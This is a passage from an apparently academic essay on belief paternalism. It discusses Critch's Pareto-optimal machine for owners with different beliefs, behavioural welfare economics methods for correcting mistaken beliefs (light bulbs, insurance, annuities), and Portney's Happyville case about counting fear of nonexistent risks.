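| Share the cake | 20 each | 20 each |

So Alice and Bob's agreement is like the duellists'. Both want the bet only because they make incompatible predictions, and at most one of them can really have a better prospect from it than from sharing. Critch describes his machine as a device for settling bets. His theorem is correct about what ex ante Pareto requires when people use their own credences, but someone who rejects that principle in the duel case could take the theorem as another reason to reject it.

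Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested such a machine in a simple simulation, on a grid with two goals, one for each owner. The first owner believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that one move in five would slip. In a world without slips, the machine headed for the second owner's goal, then turned towards the first owner's after eight successful moves. By the formula above, those moves multiplied the first owner's relative weight by about six (1 divided by 0.8⁸). In a world with slips, the machine's first move happened to slip. The first owner had given slips no chance, so his weight fell permanently to zero.

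Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing owner would see her prospects at each step, by running 100 simulations of the machine's future in the world she believed in. Her expectations stayed high until the machine turned, then fell sharply. They point out that an owner in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

### Does the losing owner have a complaint?

After the rain, Ben could complain that the decision gave his interests too little weight, since draining his field would have done twice as much good as draining Ada's. Ada can reply that he accepted the terms. He thought rain unlikely, and his interests would have had seven times the weight of hers if the night had stayed dry. He cannot ask for equal weights now, just as a homeowner cannot ask for her insurance premium back because her house did not flood.

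Ada's reply is persuasive if Ben knew the terms, knew how confident she was and could have refused. Critch assumes most of this. In his model the owners know which policy they are choosing and still disagree after learning what each other believes. He calls the assumption critical, but admits it is unrealistic when one owner has seen evidence the other hasn't. If Ada had seen a forecast that Ben knew nothing about, he would have reason to feel cheated. Critch suggests that owners might bargain over such information, with one giving up some weight to get it.

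But this is an unusual bet even with full disclosure. People normally stake a fixed sum, whereas Ben has staked how much his interests will count in all the pump's future decisions, including those unrelated to rain. A run of bad forecasts could leave him with almost no say over a machine he half owns. He might have been wise to accept such terms for a pump, but not for a system that controlled his income.

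The reply also fails for people who never agreed. If the owners are two countries, a government that is sure of its forecasts could gamble with the interests of citizens who doubted those forecasts or were not yet born. If those citizens ask why the machine neglects them, telling them that their government expected to win is a poor answer. Teresa would be giving Bill a similar answer if she told him that his guardian had approved of the gamble.

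So consent may settle whether Ada has treated Ben fairly, but it does not show that the arrangement improved both their prospects.

### One set of probabilities for everyone

An engineer could instead build Ada and Ben a pump that used the same probabilities for both. Critch proves that if the owners have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the machine maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as Harsanyi recommended. A machine that applied one set of probabilities to both owners would do the same, whatever they believed.

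Such a pump could still take the rain into account. It might start with a credence of 50% in each of Ada's and Ben's models of the weather. After the rain these would become 75% and 25%, the same 3 to 1 ratio as before, but the change would affect only the pump's forecasts. It would rely more on Ada's model and still drain Ben's field, since he has more to gain. People who think that nobody's interests should matter less because they are wrong about the facts will prefer this pump.

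However, it is a belief paternalist, and it is paternalistic towards both owners if its probabilities differ from both of theirs. By their own credences, Alice and Bob each lose 7 when a robot shares the cake instead of letting them bet. Someone who defends the sovereignty of beliefs will count both losses as real, while someone who thinks a prospect is only as good as the facts make it will say that at least one of the losses is imaginary.

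There is also a practical case for Critch's design. Owners who have to accept probabilities they disagree with may prefer to build separate machines. For a household robot this would only be wasteful, but Critch worries that countries in this position could race to develop powerful AI systems, with less time to make them safe. People who disagree may also find it hard to choose a common set of probabilities, and if one side chooses them, the other has reason to expect bias.

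Even with shifting weights, the owners would still have to negotiate their starting weights, because a policy that serves one owner and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal. The theorem also assumes that the machine has accurate information about the owners' beliefs. Critch notes that owners might misreport them to gain influence, and leaves that problem open.

Owners who want to back their own forecasts could instead use a machine with common probabilities and fixed weights, and separately bet a stated sum against each other. The separate bet would give them some of the gains they expect from their disagreement and cap what the loser pays. It would not help the duellists, because their bet has only one possible stake.

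## How behavioural economists correct for mistaken beliefs

An evaluator who sets aside people's probabilities needs better ones. Behavioural welfare economists, who study how to measure welfare when people's choices may rest on mistakes, usually look to other choices by the same people. If someone chooses differently once she understands her options, they use the better-informed choice to judge the other one. Some discard the choices a person made under a misunderstanding and use the rest to rank her options. Others put a monetary value on the misunderstanding.

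### Choices that never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, set out to measure welfare from choices alone, without a theory of what people really want. This is difficult because people choose inconsistently. In one of the paper's examples, a man takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty.

Bernheim and Rangel rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. If a man sometimes chooses strawberry jam over nothing and sometimes nothing over strawberry jam, neither ranks above the other, and they don't try to settle which is better for him. Likewise, if the lowest price someone will accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how we put the question, we can conclude only that owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her.

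This ranking never contains a cycle, even when the choices do. Suppose a woman picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks a when all three are available. She never picks b when a is available, so a ranks above b. She never picks c when b is available, so b ranks above c. She has picked each of a and c when the other was available, so those two stay unranked.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no choice included in the analysis can be classed as a mistake. If the owner of the river house has turned down flood insurance even once, and that choice counts, then insuring cannot rank above going without. The economist therefore has to correct for her beliefs earlier, when deciding which choices count. Suppose she refuses the policy at the insurer's office, then finds her old flood records, which she had misremembered, and buys it. If both choices count, neither option ranks above the other.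 If the economist discards the refusal because the owner was misremembering the records at the time, insuring ranks above going uninsured.

Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the person misperceived what she was choosing from. She may have attended to only some of the options, forgotten a relevant fact, forecast the consequences badly, or learned too slowly from experience. They want evidence of the misperception beyond the oddness of the choice. For example, suppose someone picks x when he hears the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. Learning that the room was dark, or seeing a brain scan that shows damage to his visual system, would give us a reason to trust the choice of x. They also accept simpler evidence, such as a person's own statement that she misunderstood, or her failure in a short test of the facts. When a misunderstanding is only suspected,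 Bernheim and Rangel suggest reporting the results both with and without the doubtful choice.

Someone with severe dementia may make no choices based on sound understanding. Bernheim and Rangel would then use the choices of similar people whose understanding is sound, and they accept that this is paternalism.

### What counts as a misunderstanding

In 2016 Bernheim gave a more exact account of which choices to discard. He distinguishes direct judgments, about things a person wants for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about how to get them. For example, Norma must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both but now misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas. She takes it because she likes bananas better than apples. Her liking for bananas is a sound direct judgment, but her choice of box is an indirect judgment based on a false belief.

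Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake only if the person's understanding of her options conflicts with information available to her, which he calls characterisation failure. She must also have been able to choose another option that she would have preferred had she understood her options correctly. Suppose Norma misremembers what two boxes contain and picks the one that holds pears over the one that holds apples. If she prefers pears to apples, her choice is not a mistake, because she would have picked the same box had she remembered correctly.

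Her reaction on opening the box can help show whether she made a mistake. If she says only that she wishes she had taken the apples, that is weak evidence, since she may simply have changed her mind. If she says she had expected bananas and would otherwise have taken the apples, she has identified both the false belief and the choice she would have made without it. An economist can also ask her beforehand what she thinks is in each box.

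Bernheim applies the same test to a probability. Norma has just sat a physics exam and will pay up to $60 for a security that pays $100 if she has passed. She says she has passed 70% of her science tests, but she has actually passed 90%. When reminded of this, she will pay up to $80. If no other misunderstanding turns up, Bernheim discards the $60 valuation and uses the $80 one. If she had refused to buy the security for $70, her faulty memory would have cost her $10.

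The economist does not need to know Norma's chance of passing, or how much more she would enjoy money after good news than after bad. She combines her revised probability with her own wants, and he sees only the resulting price. This method avoids having to separate beliefs from state-dependent utility, as long as the reminder changes only her beliefs. It is also a mild form of belief paternalism, because it values her earlier prospect with a probability she did not hold then but would have accepted.

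However, Bernheim's definition of a mistake covers fewer cases than belief paternalism does. Norma's understanding conflicted with facts available to her. The owner of the river house may have reasoned faultlessly from thirty dry years without ever seeing the hydrologist's measurements. Unless those measurements count as available to her, her refusal is not a mistake in Bernheim's sense, even if the hydrologist is right.

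Bernheim also asks for more proof that a choice is mistaken than some economists supply. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that people buy less when shops display prices with sales tax included than when the tax is added at the till. They took the purchases made with tax displayed as the guide to welfare. Bernheim objects that shoppers in their own survey knew about the taxes. Shoppers might have forgotten the taxes at the shelf, which would be a misunderstanding. But the labels might instead have made them dwell on handing money to the government, in which case neither choice would be mistaken.

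Economists also cannot assume that teaching people improves their choices. Bernheim describes an experiment he ran with Ambuehl and Lusardi on compound interest. One asset was $10 invested at 6% a day for 15 days, and another promised $24 after 15 days. The two are worth the same to the nearest dollar, so anyone who would pay different amounts for them has probably misjudged the first. Someone who forgot to compound, for example, would expect only $19 from it. Lessons on compounding improved people's test scores and raised the amount they would pay for such investments, which on average was a change in the right direction. But their choices were no better overall, because they had responded to the motivational parts of the lesson and raised their valuations indiscriminately.

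### Putting a price on a mistake

To set a tax or subsidy, economists need to know how large a mistake is. They usually compare what people will pay given their actual beliefs with what they will pay once informed, and treat the difference as the money value of the mistake.

If the hydrologist's measurements fully persuaded the owner of the river house, the most she would pay for flood insurance would rise by about 9,500, from about 4,900 to 14,400. That is more than the mistake costs her when the policy's price is 12,000, which is about 2,400. At a price of 4,000 or 16,000, the mistake would cost her nothing, since she would make the same choice either way.

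The answer also depends on how much the information changes her estimate. If she only half believed the hydrologist and put the probability at 10%, she would pay at most about 9,800 and would still refuse the policy. An economist who relies on her informed choice would then agree with her refusal, but a belief paternalist using 15% would not.

In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) applied the method to light bulbs. Several governments had banned incandescent bulbs, partly on the grounds that buyers overlook running costs. In a nationally representative online experiment, 1,533 Americans chose between one compact fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents. Each option sold for about $4 in shops. Participants had $10 to spend and made 15 choices at different prices. They then read two screens of information and made the same 15 choices again. One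 choice, picked at random, took effect.

Most participants read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb. A comparison group read about bulb sales instead. Before reading either, participants were willing to pay an average of $2.90 more for the fluorescent bulb than for the incandescents. The cost information raised this premium by $2.30. When the two packages cost the same, about 77% of those who had read the cost information chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the comparison group.

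To find the best subsidy, Allcott and Taubinsky looked at the people each extra dollar would persuade to switch to the fluorescent bulb. Those who needed about $1.50 off valued the bulb about $2.16 more after reading the figures, so switching made them about 66 cents better off. Those who needed about $3.50 off valued it only $1.77 more, so switching made them worse off. The best subsidy Allcott and Taubinsky tested was $3.

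A ban also forces people who dislike fluorescent light to switch, no matter how much they know about it. The table shows the effect per package sold, excluding environmental harm. The figures for buyers' own valuations come from adding up what each group would have paid before receiving the information.

| | At buyers' own valuations | At informed valuations |
|---|---|---|
| $3 subsidy | a loss of about 21 cents | a gain of about 26 cents |
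| Ban on incandescents | a loss of about $1.07 | a loss of about 44 cents |

So correcting buyers' beliefs turns the subsidy from a bad policy into a good one, but only makes the ban less bad.

The result for the ban depends heavily on about 4% of buyers, who wanted incandescents even at the largest price difference offered. Allcott and Taubinsky assumed that these buyers valued incandescents $15 more, based on answers to a hypothetical question. Without this group, the ban would have produced a small gain. An evaluator who respects people's wants has to count these buyers' loss, but nobody has observed how large it is.

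The method also rests on a more basic assumption, that the information removed the mistake and did nothing else. Allcott and Taubinsky call this perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. Participants had to answer a quiz question about the $40 saving, and 89% eventually typed the right number, but in a later survey only about 30% gave an accurate figure for the savings. Those who did had responded about a third more strongly to the information. If everyone's mistake were that much larger, the loss from the ban would be 22 cents per package instead of 44. A second experiment, with shoppers in a home improvement chain, suggests instead that the mistakes are smaller, since the information there had no statistically significant effect on what people bought.

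Telling buyers about a $40 saving raised the value they placed on the fluorescent bulb by only $2.30. An official who replaced buyers' beliefs with engineers' figures would have credited them with a far larger gain. The US government did something like this when it estimated that its lighting standards would save consumers between $27 billion and $64 billion over thirty years. The news may have had little effect because many buyers already knew roughly what they would save, or expected to break the bulb long before eight years were up. Or buyers may still have given too little weight to small savings spread over many years. Assuming this last explanation, Allcott and Taubinsky roughly calculated that the ban would produce a gain of $1.22 per package. The case for the ban depends on which explanation is right, and the choice data do not show this.

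Economists have often used a version of the method that needs no before-and-after choices. They measure how many more people buy a product when informed, then calculate the price cut that would have raised sales as much. For buyers close to switching at market prices, Allcott and Taubinsky estimated the mistake at 94 cents with this shortcut and $2.11 with the direct comparison. The shortcut fails when people make mistakes of different sizes, because someone may come to value a light bulb much more and still not buy it, and that change doesn't show up in sales figures.

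### Illness, unemployment and old age

People choosing light bulbs make mistakes about costs. In insurance, they may also be wrong about probabilities, and an economist who assumes their beliefs are correct can misjudge their attitude to risk.

In *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, Handel and Kolstad (2015) linked the health plan choices and medical claims of a large firm's employees to a survey of what the employees knew about the plans. Their estimates of how much employees disliked risk changed substantially once they accounted for what the employees did not know.

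In an invented example, an employee pays 1,500 a year extra for a generous health plan that saves her 1,000 in medical bills on average. She thinks she is paying 500 for protection against a bad year, which is worth 600 to her. She doesn't know that her employer puts 700 into a savings account for anyone on the cheaper plan, so she is really paying 1,200. An economist who assumed she knew this would conclude that the protection was worth at least 1,200 to her, and that she would be worse off if the firm withdrew the generous plan. By her own beliefs she would lose 100 from the withdrawal, but given her preferences and the correct facts, she would gain 600.

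For unemployment insurance, the relevant belief is how soon someone expects to find work. Spinnewijn (2015), in *Unemployed but Optimistic*, found that unemployed people greatly overestimate how quickly they will do so. Bernheim cites the study as in the spirit of his framework. An optimist doesn't expect to be unemployed for long, so generous long-term benefits look like poor value if we use her credence. They look better if we use a more accurate one, partly because optimists save too little and so run short of money sooner. But higher benefits may weaken people's reasons to look for work, and correcting their beliefs does not remove that drawback.

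An annuity pays an income for as long as the buyer lives. *Survival Pessimism and the Demand for Annuities* (O'Dea and Sturrock, 2023) examines a market in which insurers set prices using measured survival rates, while customers decide whether to buy using their own expectations. People who underestimate their chances of a long life will think annuities overpriced, which helps to explain why so few people buy them.

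Suppose a woman of 65 can pay 12,000 now for a single payment of 30,000 if she is alive at 85. She puts her chance of reaching 85 at 30%, so, ignoring interest and assuming she cares only about the average payout, she values the contract at 9,000 and expects to lose 3,000 by buying it. At the 50% chance given in survival tables, the contract is worth 15,000, a gain of 3,000. A government that used the tables might subsidise such contracts or make people buy them. But if both her parents died young of an inherited illness, she might be right to refuse, and a compulsory contract could lose her money. She might also refuse because she would rather leave the 12,000 to her children, which is not a mistake.

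### Means and ends

All these corrections are forms of means paternalism, which Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, contrasts with ends paternalism. He compares means paternalism to satellite navigation, which lets the driver choose the destination. He imagines a healthy man in his thirties who doesn't wear a mask in a pandemic because he doesn't believe he will fall ill. If the man wants to stay well and has misjudged his risk, correcting his estimate serves his own ends.

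Sunstein doubts that the distinction between direct and indirect judgments is as useful as Bernheim needs it to be. He points out that even Norma's taste for apples is hardly an ultimate goal. She presumably wants apples because she expects to enjoy them, so her preference is a prediction that could be wrong. Bernheim partly anticipates this objection. He allows that people may want only certain states of mind, but replies that Norma knows enough about fruit to predict how each kind will affect her.

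That answer works less well for new things than for familiar ones. In another of Sunstein's examples, a car buyer turns down a $75 safety package that includes a rear-view camera. She may underestimate the chance of reversing into someone, which is a mistake about means. She may know the chance and prefer to keep the $75, which is a matter of ends. Or she may never have used such a camera and not realise how much easier it would make parking. She would then have a false belief about her own future experience, and an evaluator could correct it only by claiming to know better than she does what she will like. That is still belief paternalism by the definition used here, but it comes much closer to overruling her tastes.

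Sunstein also goes further than belief paternalists, who would always respect choices that are well informed and free of bias. He thinks regulators should normally respect such choices, but would let them override one in rare cases, for example if people were risking an early death for something that could not be worth it on any plausible view of a good life.

### The rational agent inside

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that much of this work treats inconsistent choices as errors and tries to recover the consistent preferences behind them. They object that this approach depends on an imaginary rational agent inside each person, who knows what she wants but is surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts her choices. Thoma examines their account at length.

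In experiments, people who order a meal for a later day tend to pick something richer if they are hungry when they order than if they are not. An economist who believed in an inner agent would have to decide which order reflected the person's true preferences. Sugden thinks psychologists can explain both orders by what the person was paying attention to at the time, without assuming hidden preferences. He adds that even a perfect reasoner might weigh taste against health differently on different days, since reason alone does not determine the weights.

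Thoma presents the problem as a dilemma. If the consistent preferences are actual states of mind, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgment, which is hard to believe. If they are only the preferences she would have under better conditions, they may have little relevance to her as she is. Someone who knew everything in the library would have no wish to read, but reading can still be worthwhile for people who don't. Loeb had a similar worry about the fully informed self.

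But Thoma thinks Bernheim and Rangel can escape the dilemma. On her reading, welfare depends on people's underlying desires for things like taste, health and money, which they may never have combined into a single ranking. If someone makes conflicting choices without misunderstanding anything, their desires are too imprecise to determine a ranking, so leaving the options unranked is correct.

Economists who put a single price on a mistake cannot use the same defence. Suppose people valued a fluorescent bulb $3 more after reading that it would save $40 over eight years, but only $1 more after reading that it would save $5 a year. Both statements are true, and they are equivalent. An economist could not tell from the facts about electricity which response was the informed one, so one who followed Bernheim and Rangel would have to report that the mistake was worth between $1 and $3.

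Sugden proposes that economists stop ranking options for people. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018) he argues that they should address their advice to citizens, not to a planner, and that a person's position improves whenever she keeps all her existing options and gains a new one. An insurer improves the river owner's position by offering her a policy she is free to refuse, but a council that makes her buy it does not. Neither conclusion depends on the chance of a flood, so economists need not choose whose probabilities to use.

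Sugden's criterion avoids the question, but as a result it often can't be used to judge whether a policy is an improvement. A flood wall blocks the owner's view but makes her safer, so it removes some options and adds others. The same is true of a bulb subsidy if taxpayers have to fund it. The criterion also counts a new option as a gain even if the person will misunderstand it. Suppose a salesman offers the owner an insurance policy that excludes river flooding, and she buys it thinking she is covered. The criterion counts the offer as a gain because it expanded her options, even though she wasted her money.

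### Can the world settle it?

Defenders of belief correction can answer Infante and his colleagues by separating beliefs from preferences. No fact settles whether a person orders the right meal when hungry or when full. But Norma can open the yellow box to check her belief, and an electricity meter will show which bulb uses more power. An economist can correct mistakes of this kind by checking the facts, without appealing to an inner agent.

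This answer is good for the fruit and the running costs but weaker for probabilities. Norma's school record proves that she has passed 90% of her science tests, but not that she had a 90% chance of passing this one. As with floods, we can check the statistics someone used more easily than the probability she drew from them.

Checking someone's beliefs can show that she was wrong, but not what she would have chosen with correct beliefs, because that also depends on her preferences. Norma can show us by choosing again with the boxes open. A job seeker cannot choose her insurance again with the right expectations unless someone persuades her to hold them. If nobody can, the economist has to assume that she has stable preferences to combine with the better probability. Infante and his colleagues would expect that assumption to fail whenever her preferences change with how the economist describes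 her options.

Thoma finally asks: if economists defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, why shouldn't they also defer to people who are wrong about how to get it? Proving that someone has made a mistake doesn't answer this, since people might have the right to make provable mistakes.

The case for correcting people's beliefs depends largely on why we defer to people. Bernheim gives two reasons. The first is that nobody else can observe how a person feels, so she is the best judge of what she likes. This gives her no special authority about rivers, electricity or life expectancy, which other people can observe as well as she can. The second is that her life is her own, which Sunstein points out is an appeal to autonomy, not welfare. It might protect her decisions however poor her information, but, like Feinberg's personal sovereignty, it hardly counts against merely calculating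 her welfare with probabilities she does not hold.

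## Fear of risks that do not exist

Even an economist who refuses to use people's mistaken beliefs to value their prospects must take those beliefs into account, because they frighten people and change what they buy. Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, imagines a town whose 1,000 adults all believe that a natural contaminant in their drinking water may be causing the town's high cancer rate. Each would willingly pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The town's Director of Environmental Protection has asked the world's top ten risk assessors, several of whom work for an anti-cancer campaign, to test the substance. All ten find no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. They can't prove that it is harmless, but each would stake their professional reputation on it. The director has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents distrust all officials and are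 still frightened.

Portney asked his readers whether the yearly benefits of removing the contaminant would be $1 million, nothing or something in between. Economists generally measure benefits by what people are willing to pay, which gives $1 million. But nobody's health would improve, which suggests the benefits are zero.

A populist director, who relies on the citizens' beliefs, would pay for the clean-up. Salanié and Treich found that a paternalistic director, who relies on her own, may also pay for it, because she has to consider how citizens respond to regulation.

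### The cost of bottled water

Suppose treating a town's water would cost 30 per resident each year and do nothing for anyone's health. Until the town treats it, each resident spends 50 a year on bottled water, purely to avoid the tap. Residents think cooking and washing with tap water still puts them in some danger, and each would pay another 40 to remove that danger.

| Per head, each year | Populist | Paternalist |
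|---|---|---|
| Savings on bottled water | 50 | 50 |
| Danger removed | 40 | 0 |
| Total benefit | 90 | 50 |
| Net gain if treatment costs 30 | 60 | 20 |
| Net gain if treatment costs 70 | 20 | −20 |

The paternalist leaves out the 40 because she thinks there is no danger to remove. But the residents do spend 50 on bottles, whether or not they need to, so she should treat the water at a cost of 30. The two directors disagree only if treatment costs between 50 and 90.

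This assumes that residents will trust the treated water. For the paternalist, the savings cover the cost only if more than 60% of them go back to the tap. Portney's residents asked for the treatment system, so they would probably trust it, but people who don't believe officials about the tests may not believe them about the treatment either. Such distrust exists outside Happyville. In a talk broadcast as PBS's *Not Just a Pipe*, Manuel Teodoro of the University of Wisconsin–Madison linked distrust of government to Americans' habit of buying bottled water even though tap water is cheaper and more rigorously regulated.

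The director could try an information campaign instead. Suppose it costs 5 a head. If it convinces 30% of residents, it saves an average of 15 a head on bottled water, a net gain of 10, so treating the water is better. If it convinces 80%, it saves 40, a net gain of 35, so the campaign is better. The two policies are equally good if it convinces half. In Portney's story, skilful explanation has convinced nobody, so another campaign like it would lose 5 a head.

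If all that matters is what residents buy, though, a fake treatment plant would be better than either. One that cost 2 a head and fooled everyone would produce a net gain of 48. Residents would even have a true belief, that their water is safe. But the director would have lied to them, and if they found out, they would have good reason for the distrust that caused the problem. With a real plant, she can truthfully tell residents that she thinks the water is safe and is removing the contaminant because they want it gone.

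When people underestimate a danger, their mistake can also strengthen the case for treating water. *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* found that in many situations the effect on policy depends on how far apart the regulator's and the public's beliefs are, not on who is more worried. For example, suppose residents of two towns can buy a filter for 40 that prevents all illness from the water.

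| Per head | Town that overestimates the risk | Town that underestimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of illness without a filter | 20 | 60 |
| What residents think it is | 60 | 20 |
| What they do | Buy the filter | Go without |
| Value of treating the water | 40 | 60 |
| Value if residents knew the facts | 20 | 40 |

Treatment saves people in the first town from buying filters they don't need, and it protects people in the second town who should have bought one. The mistake adds 20 to the value of treatment in both towns.

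### Fear as a cost

Bottled water is only part of what the false belief costs Happyville, since its residents are also afraid. Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, developed a model in which a person's expected well-being depends on both the objective risk and the risk she perceives. The perceived risk matters partly because it frightens her. A simple equation shows the idea:

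Welfare = income − (objective risk × harm) − fear of the perceived risk

Suppose the fear is as bad for each resident as losing 25 a year, and treating the water would end it. The paternalist should then value treatment at 75 per resident instead of 50, so she should treat the water even if it costs 70 per resident. She still leaves out the 40 that residents would pay to remove the danger itself.

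It is hard to tell how much of people's willingness to pay reflects fear. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* reports that when a hazard arouses strong emotions, most people will pay about the same amount to avoid it even when its probability varies widely. Portney's residents might therefore offer $1,000 because they think cancer is likely, or because they think it unlikely but can't stop thinking about it. A populist who used the residents' credences to calculate expected utility could get a much smaller figure than one who added up their offers.

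People will sometimes offer large sums to avoid tiny risks. Reason's *Fear Itself* reports that law students who had read a gruesome description of cancer were willing to pay $210 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of it. At that rate, a million people would spend $210 million to prevent one case. Even that amount would not have justified many clean-ups under Superfund, the US programme for toxic waste sites. Reason cites a study by Viscusi and Hamilton in which the median cost per cancer case avoided was $388 million. This comparison leaves out any worry the clean-ups spared the neighbours and anything they would otherwise have spent to protect themselves.

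If fear depends little on probability, a project that halves a risk may leave people almost as frightened as before. A director who wants to relieve fear may have to remove a contaminant completely, even if half the money would remove nine-tenths of it. She should check whether a project makes people less afraid before she counts relief as a benefit.

### Safety spending, taxes and information

Johansson-Stenman gives rules for how best to use public spending on safety, taxes that correct people's mistakes, and information. The equation above shows the trade-off in each policy.

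Safety spending should continue until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of benefits, counting reductions in both objective harm and fear. Suppose an airport can afford one of two measures, each costing $10 million. Hidden scanners would prevent $8 million of expected harm but relieve no fear, because passengers wouldn't notice them. Visible patrols would prevent only $3 million of expected harm but relieve $9 million of fear. An official who ignored fear would reject both measures, while one who counted it would pay for the patrols.

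**Corrective taxes** apply when people harm themselves by mistake, which economists call an internality. Johansson-Stenman mentions taxes on fattening food. Suppose each burger does an average of 2.00 of damage to the eater's future health, but she thinks it does 0.50. She will eat too many. The tax that makes up for her mistake is:

Tax = (objective risk − perceived risk) × harm

Here the formula gives a tax of 1.50 a burger. If people overestimate a risk, the tax is negative, which makes it a subsidy. For example, if shoppers in a mad cow scare think a steak does 1.10 of expected harm when it really does 0.10, the formula recommends a subsidy of 1.00. The worry that eating the steak would cause does not justify a larger subsidy, because shoppers already take it into account when deciding what to buy.

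Such a tax also falls on people who don't make the mistake. Someone who already knows that a burger does 2.00 of damage will eat too few burgers if the tax adds 1.50 to the price. The planner therefore needs to know how many people make the mistake as well as how large it is on average.

Information can improve people's choices and change how afraid they are. Someone who overestimates a risk will choose better and worry less if she learns the truth and believes it. Telling someone who underestimates a risk benefits her only if her better choices outweigh the extra fear. If the burger eater would gain 5 from a better diet but lose 3 to worry, telling her is worth up to 2. If she could do nothing about the risk, telling her would only frighten her, although she might still have a right to know.

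These policies may also have to allow for mistakes that the planner cannot correct. In an earlier version of the work, *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?* (2003), Johansson-Stenman points out that people's beliefs matter when they choose for themselves among risky alternatives in a market. Suppose the expected harm from a trip is 1 by air and 6 by car, but frightened travellers think it is 10 by air, so they drive. If visible patrols at the airport cost 2 a trip and persuade them to fly, the net gain is 3 because they avoid the greater danger of driving, even if the patrols never catch a terrorist.

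### Using a belief without adopting it

Robert Pollak used the term "imagined risks" in the title of a 1998 article on cost-benefit analysis. An imagined risk can have real effects, and a belief paternalist can count those effects without treating the risk as real. In the notation used for the flood, the probabilities q are the evaluator's, but the person's own credence p can still affect the outcomes:

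Value = sum over all s of q(s) × u(what happens in s, including what she does and feels because she believes p)

Edith, one of the residents, believes the tap water may cause cancer, but she is stoical about it and drinks it anyway. The populist director thinks treating the water would benefit her, because by her own credence it would make her safer, while the paternalist director thinks it would do nothing for her. Another resident, Omar, accepts everything the experts say but feels sick at the sight of tap water and buys bottled water instead. Both directors count his spending and his disgust, even though he has no false belief.

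Defenders of sovereignty of beliefs therefore can't claim that a paternalist who treats the water has accepted their view. She has counted the bottles and the fear, and would have counted them whatever their cause. The two sides still disagree about Edith, and about the 40 that the other residents would pay to remove the danger.

They also disagree about the purpose of cost-benefit analysis. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* quotes Dudley and Mannix, who argue that a truthful analysis "will tell us what consumers think, not what the regulator thinks consumers should think". The disagreement has practical consequences in the United States. *Behavioral Economics and Regulatory Analysis* notes that the government there has required such analyses for decades. These analyses rest on the standard economic model of choice, which behavioural research increasingly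 challenges.

Dudley and Mannix are right that an analysis would mislead its readers if it replaced residents' beliefs without saying so. But an analysis that reported only the $1 million would also mislead them, since they might think the town was buying better health. An economist could avoid both problems by separately listing expected illness, fear and spending on precautions, alongside what residents would pay. Readers could then see how much of the benefit depended on a belief that the experts reject. Receipts would show what people spend on bottled water, though fear would be harder to measure.

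### Rewarding people who spread fear

One objection to counting fear is that doing so gives people a reason to cause it. A company that builds water treatment plants could start a rumour that the water is unsafe and then win the contract to clean it. Treating the water might be the best response to each scare, but a policy of always doing so could produce more scares.

How serious this is depends on how many more scares there would be. Suppose a scare occurs every ten years and, without treatment, costs residents 50 a head in bottled water, an average of 5 a year. If the town responded to each scare by treating the water for 30 a head, the average would fall to 3. The policy would be worse than doing nothing only if it made scares more frequent than one every six years.

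Refusing to treat the water also rewards companies that sell bottled water, since treatment would end their profits from the fear. Nothing in Portney's story suggests that anyone started the scare for money. The contaminant is natural, the cancer rate is above average, and even assessors from the campaign group say the substance is safe. Ignoring the residents' fear would punish them for an understandable mistake without deterring anyone.

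When someone deliberately spreads a scare, it makes more sense to act against that person than to leave the victims afraid. *Availability Cascades* discusses several possible safeguards, including peer review, a public website with information about risks, and product defamation laws, which let producers sue over false claims about their goods. But a company could also use these laws to silence someone who had found a real danger.

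Reason reports that Cass Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser want cost-benefit analysis, with careful attention to probabilities, to check public overreaction. Counting relief from fear as a benefit weakens that check, because a large enough panic can then justify almost any project. It would still help to report how much of the benefit comes from relieving fear, and to compare the project with cheaper ways of reassuring people.

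The objection is stronger when people receive money for being afraid. Portney also supposes that a company contaminated the water, the $1,000 figure came from a survey, and residents are suing. Would someone who thought the clean-up was worth $1 million a year also make the company pay $1 million a year in damages? There are good reasons not to. Residents who expect the money have a reason to exaggerate their fear, and paying them would not make the water any cleaner. The size of a benefit also doesn't determine who should pay for it. But the company put something in people's water without asking them, so it seems fair for it to pay at least for their bottled water.

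Fear is hardest to defend as a reason for policy when relieving it would harm the people others are afraid of. Suppose residents wrongly believe they will catch HIV from patients at a new clinic nearby. Their distress is real, and a paternalist director would have to count it as a reason against opening the clinic. But closing the clinic would deprive its patients of medical care because of their neighbours' mistake. An official could reasonably refuse to do that however frightened the neighbours were, whereas treating Happyville's water deprives nobody of medical care.

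## What a planner must know, and when to inform instead of overrule

A council that correctly believes people underestimate flood risk can still do harm by making them insure, because houses differ and owners often know things about their own that the council does not. In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, Manski and Sheshinski weigh people's mistaken beliefs against the planner's limited knowledge of individuals. Their planner, a belief paternalist, must either mandate one option or let people choose. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, though its main results have short proofs.

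### A town with two kinds of house

Suppose half the houses in a riverside town are low-lying and have a 25% chance of flooding, while the other half are on a hillside and have a 5% chance. Every owner has the same wealth and utilities as the owner in the original flood example, and can insure fully for 12 thousand. So each should insure if her own house's chance of flooding is above 12.4%. The owners know where they live, but the council knows only that the average chance is 15%, so if it has to choose one rule for the whole town, it will require insurance.

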